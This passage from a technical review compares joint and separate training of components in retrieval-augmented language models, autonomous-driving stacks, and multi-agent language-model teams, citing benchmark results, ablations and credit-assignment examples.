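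*RetGen* (2021) trained the document encoder as well, as did Atlas, a Meta system with up to 11 billion parameters that appeared in August 2022. For Atlas, Izacard and colleagues tried four ways of deriving the retriever's training signal from the generator. One was the marginal likelihood. Another rewarded documents that, read alone, made the correct answer more probable. A third used the generator's attention to each document, and the last measured how much the prediction worsened when one document was removed. Atlas reached 42.4% on NaturalQuestions after only 64 training examples, almost 3 points above PaLM, a model with about 50 times as many parameters and no retriever. Izacard and colleagues found joint pre-training crucial for learning from so few examples.

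| System and stage | Question encoder | Document encoder | Generator or reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM, pre-training | Updated | Updated, with index refreshes | Updated |
| REALM, question answering | Updated | Frozen | Updated |
| RAG | Updated | Frozen | Updated |
| Atlas, pre-training | Updated | Updated, with index refreshes | Updated |
| Atlas, adapting to a task | Updated | Updated or frozen | Updated |

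### Current methods

The sum over the top few documents ignores all the others, and it usually scores each document separately, even though many questions take several documents to answer.

JSA-RAG (2025), the system from the OR-QuAC experiment, addresses the first weakness by sampling passages from its second retriever, which reads the answer. This retriever proposes a passage with probability q(z|x, y), and the program gives the passage a weight w = p(z|x) · p(y|x, z) / q(z|x, y). The program then moves from the current passage to the proposed one with probability min(1, w_new / w_current). If the second retriever proposes the three Vienna documents with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, their weights are 0.25, 0.40 and 0.05. The program always accepts a proposed move from the first document to the second, and accepts a proposed move back 62.5% of the time. Over many steps, it visits the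 documents in proportion to their credit shares of 0.17, 0.80 and 0.03. The program takes 50 steps per question and trains both retrievers and the generator on the passages it visits.

The team compared JSA-RAG with the top-ten sum on three question-answering sets and two sets of conversations. With JSA-RAG, exact matches rose from 50.5% to 51.1% on NaturalQuestions and from 72.8% to 75.2% on TriviaQA. F1 rose from 25.9 to 27.8 on DoQA, which covers topics such as cooking and travel, and from 17.3 to 18.4 on OR-QuAC. The document encoder stayed frozen in these runs. On OR-QuAC, unfreezing it improved retrieval far more than switching from the sum to sampling did.

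*Direct Retrieval-augmented Optimization* (DRO; Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second weakness by treating a whole list of documents as one choice. A fixed retriever fetches 20 candidates, a language model called the selector writes an ordered list of the five it predicts will be most useful, and a generator answers from those five. Training alternates between an estimation step and a maximisation step. In the estimation step, the program samples eight lists per question and weights each by the probability that the generator assigns to the correct answer when given that list. With only two lists, at probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the weights would be 0.75 and 0.25. In the maximisation step, the selector learns to write the heavily weighted lists and the generator learns to answer from them. Because the retriever is fixed, the document vectors don't change and the index never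 goes stale.

One of their example questions is which game, Strange Synergy or Qwirkle, is a card game published by Steve Jackson Games. The passage about Qwirkle ranked only 17th among the candidates, but the trained selector included it in the list because the comparison needs both games.

Shi and colleagues also trained each component with the other frozen. The table gives F1 for the version built on Mistral-7B.

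| Components trained | NaturalQuestions | HotPotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator only | 46.8 | 44.6 | 22.6 | 40.1 |
| Selector only | 48.7 | 43.1 | 21.8 | 39.0 |
| Both | 51.0 | 47.9 | 25.3 | 43.7 |

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem* (Song, Long and Chang, February 2026) describes CoRAG, which trains a generator and a *reranker* with the same reward. The reranker reorders documents that a retriever has already found. Each response scores 1 if it contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The generator learns from this reward by GRPO. For the reranker, CoRAG tracks how often the system succeeded with each document, uses that record to assign noisy positive and negative labels, and trains the reranker to score the positives higher. The generator sees only one document at a time during training, so each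 success can be credited to a specific document.

The team trained CoRAG on about 10,000 questions from PopQA. Its accuracy on PopQA was 71.3%, compared with 66.2% after training only the reranker and 66.5% after training only the generator. On NaturalQuestions, which was not used in training, joint training gave 72.5%, compared with 62.7% for the reranker alone and 63.4% for the generator alone. On ASQA, whose ambiguous questions need answers drawn from several sources, CoRAG scored 45.8%, against 47.6% for a competing method called InstructRAG, and its citation recall was 48.9% against 70.5%. Song and colleagues attribute the weaker ASQA results to training on questions with a single short answer.

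*It Takes Two to Match*, a September 2026 paper from Apple, applies joint training within retrieval itself. Its system, CoGR, trains two keyword-writing models in turn, one for queries and one for items such as apps or products. The query model's reward is the F1 of the retrieved items, measured against relevance labels. The item model's reward is the change in total F1 across all queries when CoGR replaces one item's keywords and keeps all the others fixed.

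On Apple's app-store data, CoGR reached an F1 of 0.396, against 0.358 for the strongest of ten other methods. On WANDS, a public set of furniture-store searches, it reached 0.682 against 0.501. Training only the query model gave 0.262 on the app-store data and 0.466 on WANDS. During training, the share of single-word keywords on the app-store data fell from 37% to 13%, as longer phrases replaced vague terms such as "mobile" and "fun". No generator follows the search, so the reward still measured ordinary relevance while the two vocabularies adapted to each other.

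### The comparison with separate training

Most of these experiments compare joint training with another joint method or with training one component while the other stays frozen. In DRO and CoRAG, part of the advantage may come from training two components instead of one. A fairer test would train both components in every condition and vary only whether they are trained separately or together.

Lawton and colleagues ran this test in 2025 and found that their joint methods came within about a point of separate training on both datasets, but took nearly twice as long on HotPotQA. The two-phase scheme, which trains the generator first and then the retriever, did about as well, with 30.0% exact matches on HotPotQA and 41.0% on PopQA. It was the slowest, at 61 hours on HotPotQA. On PopQA, separate training took 3.2 hours, joint training 8 and the two-phase scheme 9.4. Training a retriever on relevance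 labels takes little compute because the generator, which is at least 66 times larger, does not have to run.

The results behind the averages vary without a clear pattern. On HotPotQA, joint training with RAG-Token beat separate training by about one point for both systems with the larger retriever, but trailed it by 0.5 and 1.1 points for the two with the smaller one. On PopQA, it beat separate training by 1.0 and 2.4 points for the systems with the smaller retriever. Differences of about a point may therefore be noise.

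Learning rates, which set the size of each update, are also harder to choose in joint training. Lawton and colleagues considered nine values for each component. Tuning the components one at a time takes 18 runs, while trying every combination takes 81. They avoided the larger search by reusing the rates from the two-phase scheme, which may have put joint training at a slight disadvantage.

They recommend separate training whenever relevance labels exist. Without labels, they recommend joint training if good learning rates are already known, and the two-phase scheme if not.

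This is the strongest evidence here against expecting large gains from joint training, but it covers a narrow case. The document encoder stayed frozen, and the OR-QuAC results suggest that freezing it limits what joint training can achieve. But a retriever trained on labels could also update its document encoder, so a fair comparison would unfreeze the encoder in both cases. Lawton and colleagues also tested only simple systems, without reranking or repeated searches for multi-step questions.

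### When joint training is likely to help

Joint training is easiest to justify when a task has correct answers but no labels showing which passages are relevant. Many tasks already come with correct outputs, but labelling passages requires someone to find the right ones among thousands or millions. Avoiding that work may be worth the extra computing time.

Unusual domains often lack labels, and general-purpose retrievers may work poorly there. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Deep Assertion Generation via Joint Training*, built a system that writes assertions, the lines of a software test that state what the program should return. The system retrieves similar tests from existing code, and its retriever learns which of them help the generator. It wrote the correct assertion 64.6% and 56.3% of the time on two benchmarks, relative improvements of 21% and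 27% over EDITAS, an earlier system with independent components. But EDITAS also used a simpler retriever and a generator that was not pre-trained on code, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of joint training.

The retriever's starting accuracy matters too. In the JSA-RAG experiments, the untuned retriever ranked the correct passage first for only 10.5% of questions on MS MARCO, a set of search-engine queries. Training with the ordinary top-ten sum raised this to 23.2%. On TriviaQA, the same retriever started at 33.3%, and the same training raised it only to 36.0%.

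Joint training is less useful when good labels exist, when the retriever already finds the right documents, or when the generator can answer without them. It can also be impractical when other applications depend on the same index. Shi and colleagues give this as a reason to train a selector on top of an existing retriever instead of changing the retriever.

### What "relevant" comes to mean

People call a document relevant if it bears on the question, but under the marginal likelihood a document is "relevant" if it raises the probability of the correct answer above the average for the listed documents. Relevance in this sense depends on the generator and on the other documents in the list. If the generator already gives "Danube" a probability of 0.95 whatever it reads, r(z) is zero for every document, and the retriever gets no signal that a page about Vienna is better than a page about Vancouver.

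Large generators often produce the answer from their parameters alone. Lewis and colleagues found that RAG correctly answered 11.8% of the NaturalQuestions questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer. In the Hemingway example, the documents' shares of the credit evened out after the generator wrote the first word of a book title, because it could complete the title from its parameters. REALM adds an empty document to each list, which can receive the credit when no retrieval is needed.

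Rewarding a retriever for finding the most useful document can also teach it a bad strategy. When REALM was trained to fill in blanks in sentences from Wikipedia, the most useful document was the page the sentence came from, because it contained the missing words. Rewarding the retriever too often for finding that page would have taught it to look for identical strings, so Guu and colleagues removed the page from the candidates.

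Several studies measured retrieval before and after joint training, using different tests of whether a document is correct:

| System and dataset | What counts as a correct document | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM, NaturalQuestions | It contains the answer | In top 5 | 13.9% | 38.5% |
| JSA-RAG, OR-QuAC | The dataset's labels | Ranked first | 31.2% | 39.6% |
| JSA-RAG, NaturalQuestions | GPT-4o's choice | Ranked first | 26.3% | 29.2% |
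| JSA-RAG, MS MARCO | GPT-4o's choice | Ranked first | 10.5% | 24.8% |
| Lawton and colleagues, HotPotQA | The dataset's labels | Recall@5 | 19.1% | 24.3% |
| Lawton and colleagues, PopQA | The dataset's labels | Recall@5 | 17.4% | 33.1% |

Retrieval improved in every row, so on these tasks the documents useful to the generator were mostly relevant too. However, these tests only approximate relevance. A passage can contain the word "Danube" without saying that the river flows through Vienna. GPT-4o chose its labels from 100 candidates fetched by a version of the same retriever, so it could not pick anything that retriever had missed. None of these studies asked people to judge the retrieved documents before and after joint training. Lewis and colleagues compared the documents RAG retrieved with the evidence that human annotators had marked for FEVER. The top document came from a marked article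 71% of the time, but they give no figure for the retriever before joint training.

Better retrieval also does not guarantee better answers. The JSA-RAG paper tested VRAG, an earlier method that also trains a second retriever with access to the answer. On TriviaQA, VRAG ranked the correct passage first more often than the top-ten sum did (36.8% against 36.0%) but gave slightly fewer correct answers (72.3% against 72.8%).

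Joint training can also make the generator depend less on the retriever. When Song and colleagues shuffled the documents for NaturalQuestions, CoRAG's accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, compared with 3.0 for InstructRAG. This makes the system more robust, but if the generator can answer well despite a poor ranking, training does less to improve the reranker. Song and colleagues suspect that this is why most of CoRAG's improvement came from its generator.

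## Driving systems: perception, prediction and planning trained together

A self-driving car needs a longer chain of components than a question-answering system. In many recent designs, these components pass one another vectors instead of text. Ordinary backpropagation can therefore train them together, but people cannot read these vectors directly.

### The classical chain

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the design that dominated self-driving for more than two decades. The car works out where it is from its sensors and a map, and then four components work in order:

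1. *Perception* turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into a list of objects, with the type, position and speed of each.
2. *Prediction* forecasts where each object will go over the next few seconds.
3. *Planning* chooses a safe and comfortable path for the car.
4. *Control* converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Every interface in this chain has a meaning that people can check. If the list contains a cyclist 12 metres ahead, an engineer can compare that entry with the recording. Engineers can also debug, improve or replace one component at a time.

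However, each hand-over discards information. In early systems, a programmer decided what to record about each object. For a vehicle, this might be its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on, according to *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, a December 2025 article in the Understanding AI newsletter. Such a list leaves out where a pedestrian is looking. If prediction then passes on only the most likely path of an oncoming car, the planner cannot allow for a less likely turn. Control receives only the finished path, so it cannot distinguish a swerve around a pedestrian from an error in the plan.

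Errors also grow along the chain. If perception gets a car's heading wrong by 5 degrees, a straight-line forecast at 10 metres per second is off by 2.6 metres after three seconds. A component trained on its own task gets no information about which errors matter for driving. A detector's loss may penalise misplacing a parked car behind the vehicle as heavily as misplacing a cyclist in front of it.

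### Three designs

Developers can keep the chain and train each stage separately, using labelled objects for perception and recorded movements for prediction.

Developers can also keep the stages of a driving system but train several of them jointly. An early example is *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020), whose system had 40% fewer collisions over five seconds than an earlier planner with separately trained detection and prediction. The two systems also represented the scene differently, so joint training may not explain the whole reduction. The team had to scale the gradient passing from the planner back into perception because training was otherwise unstable.

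The last option is a single network that turns sensor data into a path or steering commands, with no required steps in between. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, as a network of this kind that replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. A single network can still produce readable outputs. For example, EMMA, a Waymo research model built on Google's Gemini, outputs detected objects and road maps as well as paths.

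### UniAD

The best-known research example of joint training with separate stages is UniAD. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, built it as follows:

1. An image network and an encoder turn the camera images into a grid of the scene viewed from above. The grid has 200 × 200 cells, each about half a metre wide and described by 256 numbers.
2. TrackFormer detects and follows other road users, while MapFormer finds lanes, crossings and the drivable area.
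3. MotionFormer predicts six possible paths for each road user over the next six seconds.
4. OccFormer predicts which parts of the grid other road users will occupy over the next two seconds.
5. The planner produces a path for the next three seconds.

*Queries* connect the components. A query is a vector of 256 numbers that represents one thing, such as a car or a lane. It collects information from the grid through *attention*, a weighted sum over cells whose weights depend on the query and on the cells' contents. A small output layer can turn a finished query into a readable box with a position and size, but MotionFormer receives the query itself, which can hold much more information than the box's roughly ten numbers.

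Training has two stages. Tracking and mapping are trained together for 6 passes through the data, and then all the tasks for another 20, with the loss

L = L_track + L_map + L_motion + L_occupancy + L_plan.

The planning loss is the squared distance from the human driver's path plus 2.5 times a collision term. The collision term measures how far the car's box would overlap with those of other road users. It also includes the same measurement with a larger box for the car, at a lower weight, to encourage a safety margin.

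Because queries are continuous, the query for a nearby car receives gradients from the tracking, motion, occupancy and planning losses. Training pushes it to encode a correct bounding box and whatever else improves the forecasts and the planned path.

UniAD is jointly trained, but it is not end-to-end in the strict sense because the planning gradient does not reach back to the camera images. To save memory, Hu and colleagues froze the image network in both training stages and the grid encoder in the second. The planning loss could therefore change how later components used the grid, but not what the grid contained.

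The team tested different combinations of tasks on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The table shows the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, and the percentage of plans that would have caused a collision.

| Tasks trained | Distance (m) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 1.131 | 0.773 |
| All five, as separate outputs of shared features | 1.154 | 0.941 |
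| Tracking, mapping, motion and planning, linked | 1.014 | 0.717 |
| All five, linked | 1.004 | 0.430 |

The full system had 44% fewer collisions than planning alone. The version with separate outputs did worse than planning alone, even though it learned from the same five kinds of label as the full system, so the links between tasks seem to matter more than the extra labels. The readable outputs were about as accurate after joint training as when their tasks were trained alone. The tracking score went from 0.348 with tracking alone to 0.358 in the full system, and the lane score went from 0.305 with mapping alone to 0.302.

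But none of these versions was built from separately trained components, so the experiment does not compare joint training with separate training. Part of the improvement may also come from a step applied at run time, when UniAD adjusts the planned path to keep it away from cells that OccFormer predicts will be occupied. In a separate test, this adjustment reduced the average collision rate from 0.73% to 0.53%.

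### Bottlenecks and side outputs

Suppose a car's perception component produces a readable list that includes a pedestrian 12 metres ahead, and the car stops. If the planner also receives other inputs, the list may not explain why the car stopped.

If the list is a *bottleneck*, all information from perception reaches the planner through it, so an engineer can delete the pedestrian's entry and see what the planner does without it. If the planner also receives learned vectors, the list is a readable *side output*, and the planner may stop because of the vectors, whatever the list contains. A correct list shows that perception encoded the pedestrian, but not that the planner relied on that information.

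UniAD's object boxes are side outputs, because its planner reads the whole grid directly, along with a query that represents the car itself. Giving the planner access to the grid reduced the average collision rate from 1.03% to 0.88%. Hu and colleagues also show a scene in which the tracker missed a stationary car in two consecutive frames and a fast-approaching car in the first of them, but the planner still attended strongly to both places. They reasonably present this as a sign of robustness, but anyone who read only the object list would have been wrong about what influenced the path.

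To measure reliance directly, researchers can remove something from the planner's input and see whether the path changes. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, do this for planners that use queries. Their measure of reliance on object i is

r_i = ‖f(Q, e) − f(Q without i, e)‖,

where f is the planner, Q is the set of queries, and e is the car's own state, such as its speed. They applied it to SparseDrive, a jointly trained system with a query for each object. Road users that could physically affect the car's path had 9.5 times as much influence on average as those that could not. In some individual frames, though, an irrelevant object moved the path as much as a relevant one. The test removes the whole query, so it measures reliance on the learned vector and not on the readable box.

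Driving systems often detect a hazard but fail to respond adequately. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, tested two planners in NeuroNCAP, a photorealistic simulator in which another vehicle is on course to collide with the car. SparseDrive collided 28.0% of the time and DiffusionDrive, a newer planner, 37.5%. SparseDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.8% of its collisions, and DiffusionDrive in 95.9%. The researchers counted a vehicle as detected if the system found it in at least half of the frames in which it was 5 to 35 metres away. The failures therefore occurred mostly after detection, and may have included wrong forecasts of the other vehicle's motion.

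*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) reports the same gap in a driving model that also writes out its reasoning. The researchers compared simulated scenes with and without an obstacle. A linear classifier reliably detected the obstacle from the model's internal vectors, yet in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres ahead, the planned path ran into it. At 8 metres, most of the planned paths slowed nearly to a stop, but too late. In real scenes, the length of the planned path depended much more on the car's current speed than on the distance to the obstacle.

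### Why open-loop scores misled earlier work

UniAD's published scores come from an *open-loop* test, which compares the planned path with a recording of a human driver. The plan never moves the car, and nobody in the recording reacts to it. In a *closed-loop* test, a simulator carries out the plan, and the system must respond to what happens next.

Open-loop scores are easy to compute, but a planner can do well on them without using its sensors. If a car is travelling at 10 metres per second on a clear road, a program that assumes constant speed will place it 30 metres ahead after three seconds, which is often close to where the human driver went. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) tested a small network that received the car's past path and speed but no camera or lidar data. The network performed about as well as the perception-based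 planners, and its average distance error was about 20% lower. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that planners given the car's speed, acceleration and heading base their path largely on these and make less use of the sensors.

This weakens much of the earlier evidence about intermediate tasks. *MAP* (2025) reports that switching off the outputs of a baseline system's perception modules made its planning only marginally worse. The planner may not have needed those outputs, or the score may not have reflected the harm to planning. When Guo and colleagues suppressed SparseDrive's reliance on irrelevant objects, the system's official open-loop scores changed by less than 0.1 metres.

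Open-loop tests also cannot show how small errors build up. *AutoE2E* (2026) describes a system, trained on recordings of human driving, for open-source self-driving software. In a first closed-loop trial, the system completed five simulated scenes without a collision, but in four of them it left the road within 2.5 to 4.1 seconds of taking control. The researchers traced this to one input, how fast the car had recently been turning. In the recordings this input came from a human driver, but in the simulator it came from the system's own steering, so a slight turn led to more turning.

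An open-loop score can improve while closed-loop driving gets worse. Seyam and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive on scenes from Challenger, an open-loop test in which other vehicles pass dangerously close. The model's collision rate on Challenger fell from 1.67% to 0.63%, but its closed-loop collision rate rose slightly, from 37.5% to 38.8%.

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that open-loop tests are still useful because they are quick and speed up development, and that their main problems are the choice of test scenes and metrics. Its team compared planners on turns as well as straight roads, with and without the car's own speed as an input, and in closed loop.

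### Closed-loop comparisons

Bench2Drive is the dominant closed-loop benchmark for jointly trained driving systems. It runs in the CARLA simulator and has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one dangerous situation. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions, and the success rate is the share of routes completed without infractions (*Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026).

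*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, October 2026) showed that the benchmark's default controller sometimes overrode the steering of the system being tested. The controller calculates one steering angle from the system's planned path and another from the next point on the route. It uses the route angle whenever that angle is smaller or the car is far off course. In some scenarios the route angle replaced the system's in more than half of all frames, and this could cancel a swerve around an obstacle. The route points were also much farther away than in the training data, with a median distance of 65 metres instead of 5 for UniAD.

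The team corrected both problems and retested UniAD and VAD, another jointly trained chain from 2023, on ten routes. The table gives the driving scores.

| System | Original software | Steering no longer replaced | Route points also corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 | 26.06 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 | 59.32 |
| Constant speed, steering to route points | 48.57 | – | – |

Under the original rules, a program that ignored its sensors and drove at 5 metres per second came within five points of both systems. UniAD lost most of its score once it had to steer, and it completed none of the ten routes without an infraction. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues noticed that UniAD's perception and prediction worked well but that its planner made little use of their outputs, which may explain the drop. The open-loop ablation, however, had suggested that the perception tasks were crucial to planning.

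On all 220 routes, with the corrections, UniAD scored 37.6 and VAD 46.2. SimLingo, which produces its actions directly from a language model, scored 87.7, and TFv6, which combines camera and lidar data in a shared grid, scored 94.5. These differences do not show whether intermediate tasks help. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that SimLingo learned from a much stronger expert driver than many of the older systems did. The test routes also run through towns that appear in the training data, so high scores may not carry over to new places.

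NAVSIM, the other common benchmark, lies between open-loop and closed-loop testing. The driving system produces one plan, and NAVSIM simulates the car following it for four seconds while other road users keep to their recorded paths. It then scores the result out of 100 for safety, progress and comfort. *ReDrive* (2026) describes a camera-only system without explicit perception modules that scored 91.0 on the first version of NAVSIM, higher than several systems with such modules, including DiffusionDrive. *PerceptDrive* (2026) reports 90.4 for a system that builds on prior perception knowledge and uses a single front camera.

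Explicit perception modules are therefore not necessary for a high NAVSIM score, though they may still help within a given system. *Interpretable End-to-End Driving Model for Implicit Scene Understanding* (2023) removed perception tasks from a system driving in CARLA, and the version trained on all of them drove best on the main measures. PerceptDrive's planner combines three expert networks that do different work. In its internal tests, switching off the geometric network mainly made the system worse at keeping its lane and staying on the drivable area.

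None of these comparisons keeps the network, data and sensors fixed while changing only whether the components learn separately or jointly. Several designs scored well in 2025 and 2026, but these results can't be used to reliably estimate the benefit of joint training itself.

### What the companies build

Waymo, which runs the longest-established robotaxi service, describes a jointly trained driving system in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025. A sensor encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data and produces both objects that people can read and learned vectors. A vision-language model, trained using Gemini, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. The encoder and the vision-language model both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. Gradients pass through the whole system during training.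 The cars run smaller models trained to imitate the large ones.

The decoder receives vectors as well as objects, so the object list is a side output. Waymo uses the list to check the system while driving, run simulations and score driving during reinforcement learning. The company does not report how much the decoder relies on each input.

Waymo also checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) calls this independent validation layer "non-negotiable". The layer is itself partly learned. How independent it is depends on its inputs. If it uses the same object list as the rest of the system, it won't account for a pedestrian missing from that list. Waymo does not say whether the layer has its own perception.

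Tesla and Wayve, a British developer, argue for fewer hand-designed divisions between components. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, said the company's older modular system was much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Wayve argues that a single network adapts more easily to new cities. Both companies expect simple designs to outperform more complex ones as data and computing power grow. Understanding AI suggests that both companies probably understate how modular their systems are, since Wayve's diagram of its model includes a separate "safety expert sub-system".

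Waymo accepts part of this argument. It has replaced many specialised models with a few large ones, and Dragomir Anguelov, one of its research leaders, said in 2025 that there was no consensus on whether a single model would be ideal. But Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour Waymo, which has the longest record of testing.

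At an industry summit in September 2026, Nvidia product director Matt Cragun described the company's design, in which a classical stack and a learned reasoning model each propose a path and an arbitration layer chooses between them in real time. Nvidia compresses the reasoning model from 34 billion parameters to about 2 billion for use in cars. A PwC consultant told the same audience that combining rules for safety limits with an end-to-end model had become the mainstream approach, according to Nikkei Business' *E2E Autonomous Driving Summit Seminar Review* (2026), a sponsored report on the event.

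The German supplier Bosch keeps separate blocks for perception, fusion and planning but can train them end to end. Mathias Pillin, the chief technology officer of its mobility business, told a 2025 conference that training adapts the interfaces between the blocks. Yoshida reports in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that Pillin gave no clear answer when an audience member asked how interpretable those interfaces were.

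### Fleet crash records

Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This may be good evidence about the safety of its service, but it does not show how much joint training contributed, because Waymo's cars were not compared with the same cars running separately trained components.

Comparing companies does not help either, because they operate in different areas with different equipment and safety checks. Waymo's cars use lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras, and Tesla's Austin pilot began with a safety driver in the passenger seat. Even one company's record can mix several designs. Phil Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in vehicle safety, told Yoshida that a robotaxi rebuilt around end-to-end learning would be "a completely different vehicle", and that any claim that its earlier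 safety data carried over would be suspect.

### What can be tested separately

Engineers can separately test any output that has a known meaning. They can compare detected objects with labelled ones, and forecasts with where the road users went. In Waymo's modular design, according to Understanding AI, engineers who know what is in a scene can check whether the sensor encoder detected it. They can also give a path checker deliberately dangerous paths and count how many it rejects.

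A planner that reads learned vectors is harder to test alone than one that reads only an object list. An engineer can write an object list by hand, with a cyclist 12 metres ahead, for example, and see what the planner does. Because learned vectors can't be written by hand, engineers usually test a planner that reads them by producing realistic camera images and running the whole system. Seyam and colleagues needed 1.4 hours of processor time to render one clip of about five seconds.

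The alternative was to train a small adapter that converts a description of a scene into the vectors each planner expects. With the adapter in place of perception, the planners' paths differed from those of the full systems by an average of 0.62 metres for SparseDrive and 0.64 metres for DiffusionDrive, about as much as the full systems' paths differed from those of human drivers. When the adapter version predicted a collision, the full system also had one 60% of the time for SparseDrive and 67% for DiffusionDrive. The adapter version missed nearly half of the full systems' collisions, so it is useful for finding dangerous scenes but cannot show that a planner is safe.

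Some failures appear only when the whole vehicle is driving, including braking that starts too late, steering errors that compound, and a controller that overrides a necessary swerve. Because other drivers react to what the car does, Waymo considers replayed recordings insufficient and tests in closed-loop simulation. A test of perception alone also cannot show whether the planner acts on what perception has detected.

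A joint update changes several components at once, so engineers have to repeat the tests for each of them, even if the original fault was in the planner. Seyam and colleagues froze perception and retrained only the planners, so the earlier tests of the detectors remained valid. For each planner, they generated 50 dangerous scenes and added them to the ordinary training data. Closed-loop collision rates fell from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive.

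## Reinforcement learning on the final result of several language models

Gradients cannot pass through the text that language models exchange, as they can through the vectors in many driving systems, so developers train teams of these models mainly by reinforcement learning. For example, one model might plan a program, another write it and a third test it, with all three trained on a single score for whether the finished program works.

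Researchers call each model or role in such a team an agent. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) uses "end-to-end" for a single agent that handles a whole task, but developers can also train a team end-to-end.

### One reward for every model

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat the problem as a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process* (Dec-POMDP). Its main parts are:

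- n agents, where agent i is a language model with weights θ_i
- a state, the full situation, which no agent sees directly
- an observation for each agent, which is the prompt it receives
- an action for each agent, which is the complete response it writes
- a reward that depends on all the responses and is the same for every agent

Agent i chooses its response a_i with probability π_i(a_i | h_i), where h_i is the history of its own prompts and responses. The objective is

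J(θ_1, …, θ_n) = E[R],

where R is the total reward over all the turns of a run. Liu and colleagues' agents respond at the same time. In the system that Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *STRONGER-MAS*, describe, agents respond one after another, so one can read what another has just written.

As in Li and colleagues' translation system, the log-probability of a run is a sum with terms for each component. When the agents have separate weights, θ_i appears only in the terms for agent i's responses, so the policy gradient for agent i is

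∇J = E[(R − b) · Σ_t ∇log π_i(a_i,t | h_i,t)],

where t counts the turns and b is the baseline. Every agent's update contains the same factor, R − b. If the baseline is 0.4 and the program works, for a reward of 1, the training program multiplies the planner's, coder's and tester's gradients by 0.6. All three become more likely to repeat what they wrote, whoever was responsible for the success.

Giving each agent its own reward can undermine cooperation. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two agents each choose option 1 or option 2. The team earns 10 if both choose option 1, 7 if they choose differently, and 0 if both choose option 2. Suppose the designer splits the reward so that each agent gets 5 when both choose option 1, but an agent that alone chooses option 2 gets 6 and its partner gets 1. Each agent then gets more by switching to option 2 if the other stays with option 1, so the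 team settles on a total of 7. A different split would avoid this, but finding one gets harder with more agents and longer tasks.

### Credit assignment

A shared reward avoids conflicts of interest but does not show who earned it. Suppose a planner and a coder attempt the same task four times, and GRPO calculates the advantages from the final results:

| Run | Plan | Program | Reward | Advantage |
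|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Works | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Good | Fails because of a coding error | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Good | Fails because of a coding error | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Poor | Works because the coder ignores the plan | 1 | +1 |

The good plan's advantages sum to −1 and the poor plan's to +1. This update therefore makes the planner more likely to write the poor plan, although the coder caused both failures.

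With enough runs, such errors average out. Suppose good plans lead to working programs 60% of the time and poor plans 30%, and the planner writes each half the time. The average reward is 0.45, so good plans score 0.15 above average. But a reward of 0 or 1 that averages 0.6 has a standard deviation of 0.49, so it takes about 43 runs with good plans before the 0.15 difference is twice the standard error of their average reward. More agents and turns add more variation.

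If the coder ignores every plan, good and poor plans lead to the same success rate, so the average signal for the planner is zero and more runs do not help.

Developers can reduce the problem by also scoring each agent's own work, or by varying one agent's response while holding the others fixed. They can also train a model to predict how well the team should do from a given point, and reward the agents only for doing better than predicted.

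### AT-GRPO

GRPO needs several answers to the same prompt, but in a team only the first agent's first prompt is certain to be the same in every run. Later prompts contain whatever the other agents have written.

Suppose a coder revises its program in four runs. In two of them, the first draft was nearly right and the revision succeeds. In the other two, the draft was badly wrong and the revision fails. Comparing all four gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, which reflect the quality of the drafts, not how well the coder revised them. Zhao and colleagues argue that this biases the update. Subtracting a common mean only adds noise, but dividing by the group's standard deviation can add bias. Comparing only identical prompts does not solve the problem if the training program samples complete runs, because nearly every later prompt is unique.

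Zhao and colleagues' method, AT-GRPO (agent- and turn-wise GRPO), creates the comparisons it needs:

1. At each turn, the acting agent writes several answers to the same prompt, four in the experiments.
2. The program scores each answer and calculates advantages within this group.
3. The run continues from the highest-scoring answer, which becomes part of the next agent's prompt.
4. After collecting the groups, the program uses each one to update the model that wrote it.

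For two agents and four turns, this takes 32 answers per problem, the same number as four complete runs. But each answer can be compared with three others to the same prompt.

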